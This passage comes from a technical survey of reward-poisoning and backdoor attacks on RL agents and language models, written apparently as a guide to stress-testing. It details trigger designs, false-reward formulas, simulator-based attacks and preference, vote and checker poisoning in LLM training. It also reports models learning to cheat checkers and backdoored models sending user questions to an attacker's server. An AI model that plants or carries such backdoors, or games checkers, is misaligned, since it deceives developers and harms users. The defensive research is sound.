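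The attack raises the values of all actions together. Suppose the data cover one action with a true value of 8, and CQL gives the untried actions a value of 3. If false rewards raise every value by 6, the agent estimates 14 for the familiar action and 9 for the untried ones. It still prefers the familiar action, so an evaluation at the end of offline training shows no loss of performance. Once online training starts, clean rewards bring the familiar action's estimate back down to 8. The untried actions are still at 9, so the agent switches to them, and performance collapses if they are bad. Further clean experience eventually corrects their values too.

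The attacker finds the false rewards by two-level optimisation on a substitute agent, without access to the victim or the online environment, and alters 2% of the records. In tests on a grid game and three simulated robots, Yu and colleagues found that performance stayed intact during the offline stage, then dropped significantly during online fine-tuning. A stress test for such a system has to continue into the online stage and include a clean baseline there, because agents often lose performance when they switch to online training, even without an attack.

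In federated training, several participants train copies of an agent on their own data and send only the updated networks to a server, which combines them without receiving anyone's rewards. In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi studied a single participant with poisoned rewards, such as an internet-connected device that an attacker buys, enrols in the system and supplies with false sensor signals. The attacker trains a private critic to work out the most harmful rewards and a public critic to share with the server. In experiments with PPO and a simpler algorithm on six control tasks, one such participant could damage the shared policy. They predict from theory that the loss grows with the square of the attack budget, and that systems with few participants or a high learning rate are more exposed. To test a system for this weakness, a tester can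 poison one participant, score the combined policy and repeat this with different numbers of participants.

### Could anyone carry out these attacks?

Yu and colleagues object that attacks on online learners are infeasible in many practical situations because they need access to the online environment. The attacker has to see each state and action and change the reward before the learner uses it. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the computation required and the uncertainty of environments make poisoning difficult in practice.

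Xu and Singh reply that in many applications people supply the reward. A malicious user can see what the agent did and then choose what feedback to give, without intercepting anything. Speed is not much of an obstacle either, since the 136 seconds for action evasion on Swimmer covered 600,000 steps, or about a quarter of a millisecond per step.

An attacker may not need prior knowledge to succeed. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who faces a series of learners and starts with no information about them or the environment. The attack provably comes close to the best attack possible with full knowledge. In a 2024 paper that Bokang Zhang and Junfeng Wu co-wrote, the attacker also doesn't know the environment's dynamics, but can alter both the reward and what happens after each action, which requires more access than altering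 the reward alone.

These replies answer the objection about knowledge better than the one about access. In the online experiments of Xu and colleagues and of Xu and Singh, the attacker saw every step of every episode and could alter any reward, but a user who gives feedback controls only their own episodes. If hostile users supply 10% of Hopper's episodes and subtract 25 for a penalised action, honest feedback from other users reduces the average penalty to 2.5. That is less than a good agent earns in one step and may not be enough to change the policy.

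The objection is much weaker when a supplier provides the simulator or dataset, because a hostile supplier could build action evasion into the simulator or run policy contrast on the whole dataset. The developer should choose the test based on who provided the simulator or dataset.

| Possible attacker | What they can see and change | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator supplier, or intruder in the reward service | Every step as it happens | Action evasion and action inducing in all episodes |
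| Users or raters | Their own episodes | The same attacks in a fixed share of episodes |
| Dataset supplier | All records before training | Policy contrast and random-policy attacks, continued into any online stage |
| Participant in federated training | Their own local training | One poisoned participant |

When rewards come from users or raters, the developer can increase the share of hostile accounts from one set of runs to the next until performance drops or the target behaviour appears. That share is easier to compare with a real system than a percentage of altered steps, because the developer can estimate how many accounts an attacker would need to reach it.

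## Testing for hidden triggers

The tests described so far detect agents that perform badly or keep taking the attacker's preferred actions. An agent with a backdoor does neither until it observes the trigger. If the trigger is a small checkerboard that a video game never draws, the agent can play thousands of ordinary test games without showing any sign of the backdoor.

A developer can plant a backdoor in a sandbox copy of the training run and measure how well it works. The result shows whether an attacker with the same access could plant one in the real run. It doesn't show whether a finished agent already contains a backdoor. To test for that, the developer would have to guess the trigger, which could be instant, such as a patch of pixels, or sequential, such as a particular series of actions over four steps (*BehaviorGuard*, 2026). Clean training data don't rule out a backdoor either,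 because one attack described in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) edits the trained weights directly.

### Measuring a backdoor

Attack success is the average probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present:

attack success = average of π(a⁺ | δ(s)) over states s

Here a⁺ is the target action and δ(s) is the state s with the trigger added. Clean performance is the agent's average return without the trigger. The tester compares this with the return of agents trained without an attack. A successful backdoor scores well on both measures.

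The tester can measure attack success by recording ordinary episodes, adding the trigger to every observation and checking the agent's action probabilities. If actions are continuous, any action within a set distance of the attacker's target action can count as a success.

As with an imposed policy, the tester should compare the attack success rate with the rate for clean agents. Attack success doesn't measure harm. If the target action is to stand still in a game where standing still rarely matters, the agent may lose few points even at 100% success. The tester should therefore also record the agent's return with the trigger present.

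### Fixed rewards for the target action

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to demonstrate a backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. The attacker adds a patch to the top left corner of some frames during training. In these triggered states, the agent receives a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. The penalty is important because, as explained earlier, giving every action the same bonus would leave their advantages unchanged.

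The stronger attacker also controls the agent's actions. It forces the target action in half of the triggered states and a different action in the other half, so the agent experiences both rewards. The weaker attacker can change only observations and rewards, so it has to wait for the agent to try the target action.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games. Targeted attacks could work with as few as 20,000 triggered states out of 80 million, or 0.025%. In Breakout, they counted how many consecutive triggered frames an agent saw before losing a life. Agents under the stronger attack averaged 24 frames, while normal agents averaged 723. Without the trigger, the attacked agents averaged 660 frames and the normal agents 613. So little poisoned data can be enough for the same reason as in the language-model experiments described earlier.

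*BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reduced the share further by adding the trigger only in states where the target action would do the most harm. This harm, called the attack value, is the action gap between the best action and the target. The attacker poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest seen so far. The attacker needs a simulator of the clean environment to estimate these values.

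Their attacker also adjusts the trigger pattern so that triggered and clean frames produce similar training gradients. As with the gradient alignment described earlier, training on clean data then tends to reinforce the backdoor instead of erasing it. The main version of the attack changes observations, rewards and actions, and a version that did not change actions was less successful.

Cui and colleagues' attack poisoned 0.002% to 0.003% of the training data and reached a 100% success rate in all four Atari games they tested. Without the trigger, the agents performed at 94% to 100% of normal. In the same comparison, TrojDRL's success rate was 99% in Pong but only 16% to 35% in the other three games. In Breakout, adding the trigger to just 0.47% of the frames after training cut the agent's score by 85%.

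### Why a fixed reward can fail

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that attacks using fixed rewards cannot work in every environment. In a triggered state, the critic learns the fixed reward plus whatever return follows the action. If an action other than the attacker's target leads to a large enough later return, the agent will take it despite the penalty.

Their attacker waits until an episode is over, when the later rewards are known. It then picks some steps at random, adds the trigger to those observations and replaces each reward with

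false reward = b − γV(s′)

where b is +c for the target action and −c for any other. The attacker estimates V(s′) by adding up the discounted rewards that followed in the recorded episode. Subtracting γV(s′) cancels the later return, so only b affects the agent's choice. In practice, the attacker can also multiply the second term by a setting α to make it weaker.

Suppose the target action ends the episode with no reward, while a second action earns nothing at first but leads to a reward of 10 on the next step. With γ = 0.9, this second action has a clean return of 9. The table compares the two methods with c = 1.

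| Action in the triggered state | Clean return | Fixed reward | Return with fixed reward | Dynamic reward | Return with dynamic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Other | 9 | −1 | 8 | −10 | −1 |

With fixed rewards, the agent earns 8 by ignoring the trigger and 1 by obeying it. The attacker would need c above 4.5 to reverse this, and might need a much larger value in a different state. The dynamic reward of −10 cancels the later return of 9 and leaves the penalty of 1, so the agent does better by obeying.

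#### Effects on clean states

The attack also has to keep the trigger from distorting the values of the states that lead to it. Suppose that state P leads to the state in the example and that moving there earns nothing. The clean value of P is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Once the agent obeys the trigger, the triggered state is worth only 1, so P would appear to be worth 0.9 whenever the trigger followed. The attacker prevents this by adding

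γ × (clean value of the next state − its value with the trigger)

to the reward at P. Here that is 0.9 × (9 − 1), or 7.2. P is then worth 7.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.1, the same as before.

Fixed rewards have no such correction, so part of the bonus reaches the values of clean states. If a share β of states contain the trigger and the agent has learned to obey it, each extra step earns an average bonus of βc. This can favour long episodes, as the constant bonuses discussed earlier do. For example, suppose finishing a task earns 1 and no other step earns anything. With γ = 0.99, waiting one more step reduces the return by about 0.01. TrojDRL's settings of β = 0.025% and c = 1 give an average bonus of 0.00025, which is too small to offset that loss. With β = 0.5% and c = 40, the average bonus is 0.2, so waiting increases the return. BadRL's rewards are also fixed, but it poisons about a tenth as many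 states as TrojDRL, which keeps this side effect small.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that under the SleeperNets attack, the best policy always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present and remains optimal in clean states. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the policy's exact values and that triggered states never occur naturally. It also covers only the best policy, which a real training run may not find.

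#### How well dynamic rewards worked

The SleeperNets paper tested its attack on PPO agents in six tasks, including Atari games, driving and Bitcoin trading, with three training runs for each. The attack success rate was 100% in every task, and average returns without the trigger were at least 96.5% of normal. The attacker changed observations and rewards but no actions. Under the same restriction, success rates ranged from 57% to 99.8% for TrojDRL and from 0.2% to 99.3% for BadRL.

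BadRL's 0.2% result came from Highway Merge, where the agent should move left to make room for a vehicle joining the road and the attacker wants it to move right. Few states in this task have a high attack value, so BadRL rarely poisoned anything. The version tested also lacked BadRL's adjusted trigger. The two papers also measure attack success differently. Cui and colleagues count only the states where their attacker chose to show the trigger, while Rathbun and colleagues average over all states in an episode.

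Cancelling the later return greatly increased attack success in some tasks and had no effect in others. In a car-racing game with c = 10, attack success was 22% without the cancellation (α = 0), 74% at half strength and 100% at full strength. In Breakout, it was 100% at all three settings. A developer who tests only Breakout could conclude that the attack is just as dangerous without the cancellation.

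### Attacks that respect the reward range

Dynamic rewards are often easy to spot because they can fall outside the task's natural range. In the earlier example, a reward of −10 appears in a task whose true rewards lie between 0 and 10. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports that TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from about −5 to +6 in the Atari game Q\*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A check that rejects rewards outside the natural range would catch these without rejecting any true ones.

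They then required every attacker to keep its poisoned rewards within the range of the true rewards seen so far. The table compares SleeperNets with and without this limit. The two sets of results come from different papers, which used different amounts of poison, shown in brackets.

| Task | SleeperNets, no limit | SleeperNets, limited | TrojDRL, limited | Q-Incept, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
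| Highway Merge | 100% (0.5%) | 1.5% (10%) | 1.2% (10%) | 61.6% (10%) |
| Safety Car | 100% (0.5%) | 87.0% (0.1%) | 54.0% (0.1%) | 100% (0.1%) |
| Q\*bert | 100% (0.03%) | 55.6% (0.3%) | 22.5% (0.3%) | 100% (0.3%) |
| Breakout | 100% (0.03%) | 100% (0.1%) | 99.3% (0.1%) | 100% (0.1%) |

In Highway Merge, SleeperNets almost completely failed despite being allowed 20 times as much poison. True rewards in this task are always positive, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. Breakout offers little protection because the player can often stand still for several steps without hurting its score.

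Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the target action ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the first action is worth 99. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can make the target action worth at most 1. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often during training doesn't help, because the agent still experiences that action's poor results. Q-Incept, the paper's new attack, gets around this limit by rewriting the agent's recorded actions.

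Q-Incept instead waits until the agent has taken the good action. It then adds the trigger to the recorded observation, replaces the recorded action with the target action and raises the reward to 1, which is within the range. The target action now appears to have led to the good outcome, so the agent learns to value that action at 100 when the trigger is present.

To find suitable steps, the attacker trains its own DQN on the agent's clean experience. The attacker relabels the action on steps where the agent's action was better than average. If the action was worse than average, the attacker keeps it as recorded and, unless it was already the target action, gives it the lowest reward seen so far. The attacker also adjusts the reward on the previous step, as far as the range allows, to limit the effect on clean states.

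The relabelling was essential to the attack in a simulated network-defence exercise, where attack success was 93% with it and below 5% without it. A range check is therefore useful against an attacker who can change only observations and rewards, though its value depends on the task. If an attacker could also edit the stored actions, the developer should run Q-Incept as a separate test.

### Choosing the trigger and its timing

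A test result may be weak because the trigger was poorly chosen. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied which part of the observation the trigger changed and what value it used. Both attack success and normal performance fluctuated widely, and some combinations failed completely.

In Hopper, an agent exposed to triggers from the start of training soon learned to respond to them but never learned to hop. The attacker therefore waits until the agent's performance levels off. At regular intervals, it compares the latest scores with those from just before and begins the attack when a statistical test shows no significant difference.

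The attacker then chooses the part of the observation that most influences the agent's actions, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Finally, it adjusts the trigger's value by following the policy's gradient, while staying within the environment's limits. With PPO, attack success reached 98% in Hopper and 99.9% in Acrobot, a simpler task, with normal performance close to that of clean agents. A sandbox test should include attacks that start late, which an inspection of data from early in a run would miss.

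#### Important records in a fixed dataset

With an offline dataset, the attacker can choose which records to alter before training begins. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, train a critic on the clean data and select the 5% of records with the largest temporal-difference errors, which have the strongest effect on value learning. They change the state, action and reward in each one:

- The trigger sets one feature of the state to its 95th percentile, a high but valid value. They choose a feature that normally varies with others, so the combination is unusual even though each number looks normal.
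- The critic's gradient shifts the recorded action towards a worse one nearby. Staying close to the original action helps because offline algorithms avoid actions unlike those in the data.
- The reward becomes the 75th percentile of all rewards in the dataset, so it passes a range check.

The table gives the average returns of agents trained with CQL, one of the offline algorithms tested earlier, when the trigger appeared at different intervals.

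| Robot | No trigger | Every 50 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,430 | 3,176 | 3,166 | 452 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,726 | 4,266 | 3,669 | 2,873 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 1,930 | 1,377 | 33 |

A tester who showed the trigger every 20 steps would see Walker2d lose 8% of its return and could easily miss the collapse that happens when the trigger appears every 10 steps. The test should vary how often the trigger appears. These figures also don't measure how often the agents took the attacker's action, since a robot might recover from a few bad steps.

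Which records were altered mattered more than how many. When Zhao and colleagues altered 5% of records at random instead of selecting them, the Walker2d agent still scored 2,972 with the trigger appearing every 10 steps. Altering the 10% of records with the largest errors cut the Hopper agent's return from 1,941 to 937 even when the trigger was absent, a drop that an ordinary performance test would reveal.

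### Moving from simulation to a real robot

A trigger that works in simulation may fail when a camera sees it from a different angle or in different light. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates using a camera and a laser distance sensor. The trigger, a printed patch on the floor, changed the camera image but not the laser readings, which varied each time the robot approached the patch.

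One study trained PPO policies in simulation, poisoning 5% of the training steps for each attack, and then ran them on a real robot. On the robot, the attack success rate was 21.3% for SleeperNets, 34.5% for TrojDRL, 57.0% for BadRL and 83.5% for the study's own attack. With the study's attack, the robot still completed 89.1% of its normal trips, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy.

One attack uses an image-generating model to produce many versions of a trigger patch, then trains the agent on them by adding them at the steps with the largest positive or negative advantages. With a single fixed patch, attack success fell to 43.4%. When an older attack fails on a robot, the cause may therefore be its trigger rather than a secure training run.

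Huang and colleagues leave the reward function unchanged and add a separate training step that pushes the policy directly towards the target movement whenever the patch is present, so they do not test reward poisoning. An attacker would need to control the training code to add this step.

### Backdoors without false rewards

All the attacks in this section put the trigger into the agent's observations, and most also falsify rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack can work without false rewards. The attacker supplies a customer with the simulator, which receives the agent's actions and returns the next state. The customer's own code computes the rewards, and the attacker can neither see nor change them.

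The attack, called Daze, works as follows:

1. The simulator runs normally most of the time but occasionally adds the trigger to a state.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent continues as usual.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. With continuous actions, this lasts longer the further the agent's action was from the target.

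During training, an agent that ignores the trigger loses control, and its actions become random. Random actions give poor results in almost any task, so the agent earns less and learns to take the target action to keep control. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what task the customer is training for. After deployment, the robot actually carries out the target action.

The critic's predictions are correct for the simulator it trained in. It learns that a triggered state is worth about as much as a clean one if the agent takes the target action, and less otherwise. An agent that always takes the target action in triggered states never loses control, so the best behaviour in clean states doesn't change.

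The table shows the results for PPO agents on three simulated robots with the trigger in 1% of states. For comparison, it includes a version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions.

| Task | Attack success, Daze | Attack success, SleeperNets | Clean return, Daze | Clean return, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
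| Reacher | 98.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

In Hopper, the simulator took control from the agent on only 0.3% of steps. In four Atari games, Daze achieved attack success rates of 97.6% to 99.9%. SleeperNets reached 100% in those games, so its failure on the simulated robots may come from how the researchers adapted it. That failure is therefore weak evidence that reward attacks cannot work on the robots.

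Rathbun and colleagues also moved poisoned policies onto two real robots. When the trigger was present, one drove forward into another robot at an intersection, and the other turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was delivering. These demonstrations show the behaviour can carry over to hardware, but they don't give a success rate.

Protecting the reward channel would not stop this attack. If the developer recomputed every reward from the logged states, the results would match the logged rewards, because each reward is correct for what happened in the simulator. The attack falsifies how the agent's actions lead to the next states. A developer could look for this by replaying logged states and actions in a trusted simulator, although deliberate randomness in the supplied simulator could hide the differences. Before relying on an outside supplier, the developer can measure the danger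 by adding Daze to their own simulator as a small program between the simulator and the agent.

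## Assessing reward poisoning in language model training

A language model trains on prompts and on rewards for its answers, and an attacker may be able to falsify either. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually arrives when the answer is complete. Developers typically first train the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning or a related method to make high-scoring answers more likely.

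### Where the rewards come from

| Reward channel | What an attacker can falsify | Where the false value goes |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Which of two answers counts as better | Into a reward model's training data, or directly into the policy's loss |
| Reward model | Its training data or weights | Into the score of every answer it grades |
| User votes | Upvotes and downvotes | Into the data for the next round of training |
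| Automatic checker | The answer key, the tests or the checking program | Into the reward for each answer, usually 1 or 0 |

A reward model is a network that gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x,y). It learns from pairs in which a person preferred one answer, y⁺, to another, y⁻. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give the usual loss for one pair:

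−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swapping the label makes training push the two scores in the opposite directions. Suppose every honest rater prefers answer A to answer B, and an attacker swaps a share q of the labels. The loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log((1 − q)/q). With q at 5%, A still leads by 2.9, and the ranking reverses only when q passes 50%. But if a trigger phrase appears almost only in the attacker's pairs, q can be close to 100% for prompts that contain it, even when those pairs are a tiny part of the dataset.

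Automatic checkers compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers and identifies four places where errors enter: the reference answers, the step that extracts the final answer from the text, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker. An attacker could use any of the four. False rejections caused by an attack might not stand out, because checkers already make many without one. In one audit cited in the survey, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

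A developer can find out which stage matters most by corrupting one stage at a time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this with seven degraded checkers. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model against each one while an exact checker also scores every answer. In every repeated run, training against one checker that accepted answers too readily led to a lower true reward than training on exact rewards.

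### Poisoned preferences and votes

The first attacks of this kind falsified human preferences. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Rando and Tramèr tampered with feedback data in 2023 so that a model behaved harmfully when the prompt contained a particular word. A 2024 attack called RLHFPoison poisoned a reward model to make answers much longer.

Sanderson and colleagues later tested whether such attacks survive several stages of training. They planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then trained the models on preference pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. In the poisoned pairs, the attacker swapped the two answers whenever the trigger appeared.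 The table gives results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

DPO on clean data appeared to remove the backdoor, but swapping a few labels brought it back. The percentages are shares of different datasets, so the same percentage can mean a different number of examples in each row. The fine-tuning percentage is a share of 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22.

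PPO was harder to poison. Swapping 5% of the reward model's preference labels had almost no effect alone, and neither did poisoned fine-tuning followed by clean PPO. In combination they restored the backdoor in the larger models, while the smallest one resisted. The training objective suggests a reason. PPO maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this objective is

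π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

If β is 0.5, a false bonus of 2 multiplies an answer's odds by about 55. An answer that began with a probability of one in a million would still be very rare, and PPO can't reward it until the model writes it. Earlier poisoning probably makes the harmful answers common enough for PPO to sample and reinforce them.

#### What one user can do

A user who can only vote can't choose what the answers say, because the model writes them. In the attack described in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the user gets around this by prompting the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the false one. Votes have the most effect when the model is about equally likely to give either answer, since training then has room to change the probabilities.

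The researchers first measured how much damage false feedback could do if the attacker could write examples directly into the training set. With 200 false examples in a set of 2,000, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. An attacker limited to prompts and votes could also insert false claims and insecure coding habits with hundreds of interactions. The attack worked with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from single votes instead of pairs.

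These tests simulated the feedback logs, and the attacker supplied a tenth of the data in the main experiments. A company with millions of users would collect far more honest votes, but very few of them may concern the attacker's chosen subject, as in the news-site example.

#### How many labels an attacker has to flip

For a simplified policy with fixed features, the number of flips needed has a lower limit. Yang and colleagues' 2026 attack paper, discussed earlier, showed that each flipped label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed vector. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target policy. Training settles on the target only if the flips cancel g†. One flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, where β is now a setting in the DPO loss, so Yang and colleagues obtain

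number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

If ‖g†‖ is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. The loss is summed over all pairs, so ‖g†‖ usually grows with the amount of honest data that contradicts the target. Reaching this minimum is necessary but may not be sufficient, since a particular dataset may require many more flips or make the target unreachable. In a full neural network, the shift from each flip depends on the current weights, so the formula is not guaranteed to hold.

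The same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They score each pair by how far flipping its label would move the gradient. Their Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these pairs but reduces their weight. Swapping the answers in a pair doesn't change its score, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't influence which pairs the defence removes.

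Trimming also discards honest information, and the proven limit on the remaining error does not show that it is better than ordinary DPO. Without a defence, K flips among N pairs can change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and the paper's general limit for Trim-K includes that same quantity plus further terms. Trimming can still do better in practice, particularly when the flips fall on high-scoring pairs and the remaining data contain much the same information as the removed pairs. Most of the experiments use the simplified policy, and the tests on small nonlinear policies are only preliminary.

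### Poisoning without a value network

Many developers now train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the model writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, an uncorrupted checker gives each a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal. The language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) skips the update for any batch in which every advantage is 0.

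Now suppose an attacker changes one of the eight rewards to 1. The average becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The falsely rewarded answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or 2.65, and the other seven have −0.38. Training makes that wrong answer more likely, so reward poisoning can work without a critic.

The effect depends on how many of the other answers are correct:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of the wrong answer, honest | After a false reward | Advantage of correct answers, honest | After a false reward |
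|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.65 | none | none |
| 1 | −0.38 | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.73 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +0.77 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| 7 | −2.65 | 0 | +0.38 | 0 |

In the last row, the false reward makes all eight rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from its one mistake. In the first row, the model learns only from the false reward. Hard prompts are therefore especially vulnerable to poisoning, because the model gives no correct answers that would be rewarded alongside the wrong one.

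Some variants of GRPO change this calculation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the first row would be 0.875 and −0.125. DAPO discards groups in which all answers have the same reward, so it would drop the correctly rewarded group of eight wrong answers but keep the poisoned one.

An attacker gains nothing by giving all eight wrong answers a reward of 1, because their advantages are again zero. If the attacker rewards m of the eight, the positive advantages add up to √(m(8 − m)), which is 2.65 when m is 1 and reaches its maximum of 4 when m is 4. The model therefore stops learning if the checker accepts every answer, but it can learn something false if the checker accepts a particular kind of wrong answer.

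#### What a critic adds

A critic lets the effect of a false reward persist and spread to other inputs. GRPO calculates a new average reward for every group, so its baselines use only clean rewards once the attack stops. With either method, the policy keeps what it learned from false rewards until further training changes it.

A single outlier can do more damage in PPO than in GRPO. Raising the false reward from 1 to 1,000 in the GRPO example leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The distortion also stays within one group of eight, while the outlier in the earlier PPO example distorted advantages across the whole batch.

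GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while a good critic can assign credit more precisely by estimating how each token changed the expected reward. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) exploit GRPO's uniform credit in decentralised training, where several participants write answers and share them. The attacker submits correct answers that contain an unwanted phrase. The attacker doesn't tamper with the rewards, but the phrase gets the same credit as the reasoning. When a quarter of the participants were malicious, the phrase appeared in almost all of the honest participants' answers within about 40 rounds of training. PPO with a critic could be vulnerable too, because a critic doesn't necessarily learn that the phrase was irrelevant.

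### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Language models can still learn when many rewards are randomly false, with or without a critic. In a PPO run that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after clean training. Another model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30%, so one successful run is weak evidence that a different model would also improve.

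Far fewer false rewards can damage training if the model can learn how to obtain them. In one set of arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When a different false reward of this kind appeared only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

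These experiments simulated faulty checkers, but an attacker could introduce the same fault. A developer who measures a checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers may miss the fault, since the model might rarely produce the key word until training begins to reward it. Using a trusted second checker to score the answers the model produces during training would show a growing gap between the two checkers' rewards.

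### Poisoned prompts with an honest checker

Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor without changing the checker or any of its verdicts. They added a small number of prompts to the training set, with tasks in which harmful responses tend to earn the reward for a correct answer and refusals do not. Ordinary training then weakens the model's safety behaviour when the backdoor's trigger is present.

The attack therefore falls outside the strict definition of reward poisoning. A false answer key would make the checker give the wrong reward, but here the reward is right and the attacker has designed the task itself to teach bad behaviour. As with the Daze attack, recomputing the rewards would not reveal the problem.

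The researchers tested five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding tasks, using GRPO. They added 200 poisoned examples to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000. The trigger reduced safety performance by an average of 73% across several benchmarks. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses to triggered requests after training on mathematics.

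| Model | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Without the trigger, safety scores stayed within one point of those from clean training, and performance on the intended tasks was similar. A developer therefore has to check where the prompts came from and what behaviour each one rewards, as well as whether the answer key is right.

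### How clean rewards can amplify an earlier backdoor

Reinforcement learning with clean prompts and rewards can still strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, using poisoned examples that taught models to send the user's question to an attacker-controlled server and use the reply in their answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of answers.

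The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with GRPO on clean data. Afterwards, the models called the server on 40% to 98% of inputs like those in training, and on 13% to 30% of held-out questions from other datasets.

The behaviour spread because the attacker's server returned correct answers, so an answer that used it usually received a higher reward than the model's own attempt. In the Qwen runs, which used groups of four answers, a correct answer that called the server had an advantage of 1.73 if the other three were wrong. A false reward would have produced the same advantage, but here the checker made no mistake. In one run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% while the rate of server calls rose from 2% to 97%. To a developer watching only the reward, the run would have looked like excellent progress.

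When Lai and colleagues planted the backdoor with a lower share of poisoned examples, 600 steps of training did not amplify it. The attack also needs outside network access during training and a server that stays reachable. The test server held correct answers to every training and evaluation question, which is close to the best case for an attacker.

Clean training had the opposite effect in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments and suppressed the planted backdoor almost completely. The results probably differed because the two behaviours affected the reward differently. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor produced harmful answers, which a clean reward model scores poorly, whereas calling the server helped the model solve its tasks. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress behaviour that lowers the reward and amplify behaviour that raises it.

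A similar effect can occur by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that first learned from another model's worked answers, 1.2% of which contained attempts to cheat the checker. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

An attacker could plant the original behaviour even earlier. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch. After further training on clean data, the largest model ran the attacker's command in about 92% of triggered cases. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn of similar dangers from poisoned datasets and model checkpoints supplied to developers of coding agents. A developer who starts from someone else's model should test it again after reinforcement learning, even if the original model passed the same test.

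#### What the server's replies taught

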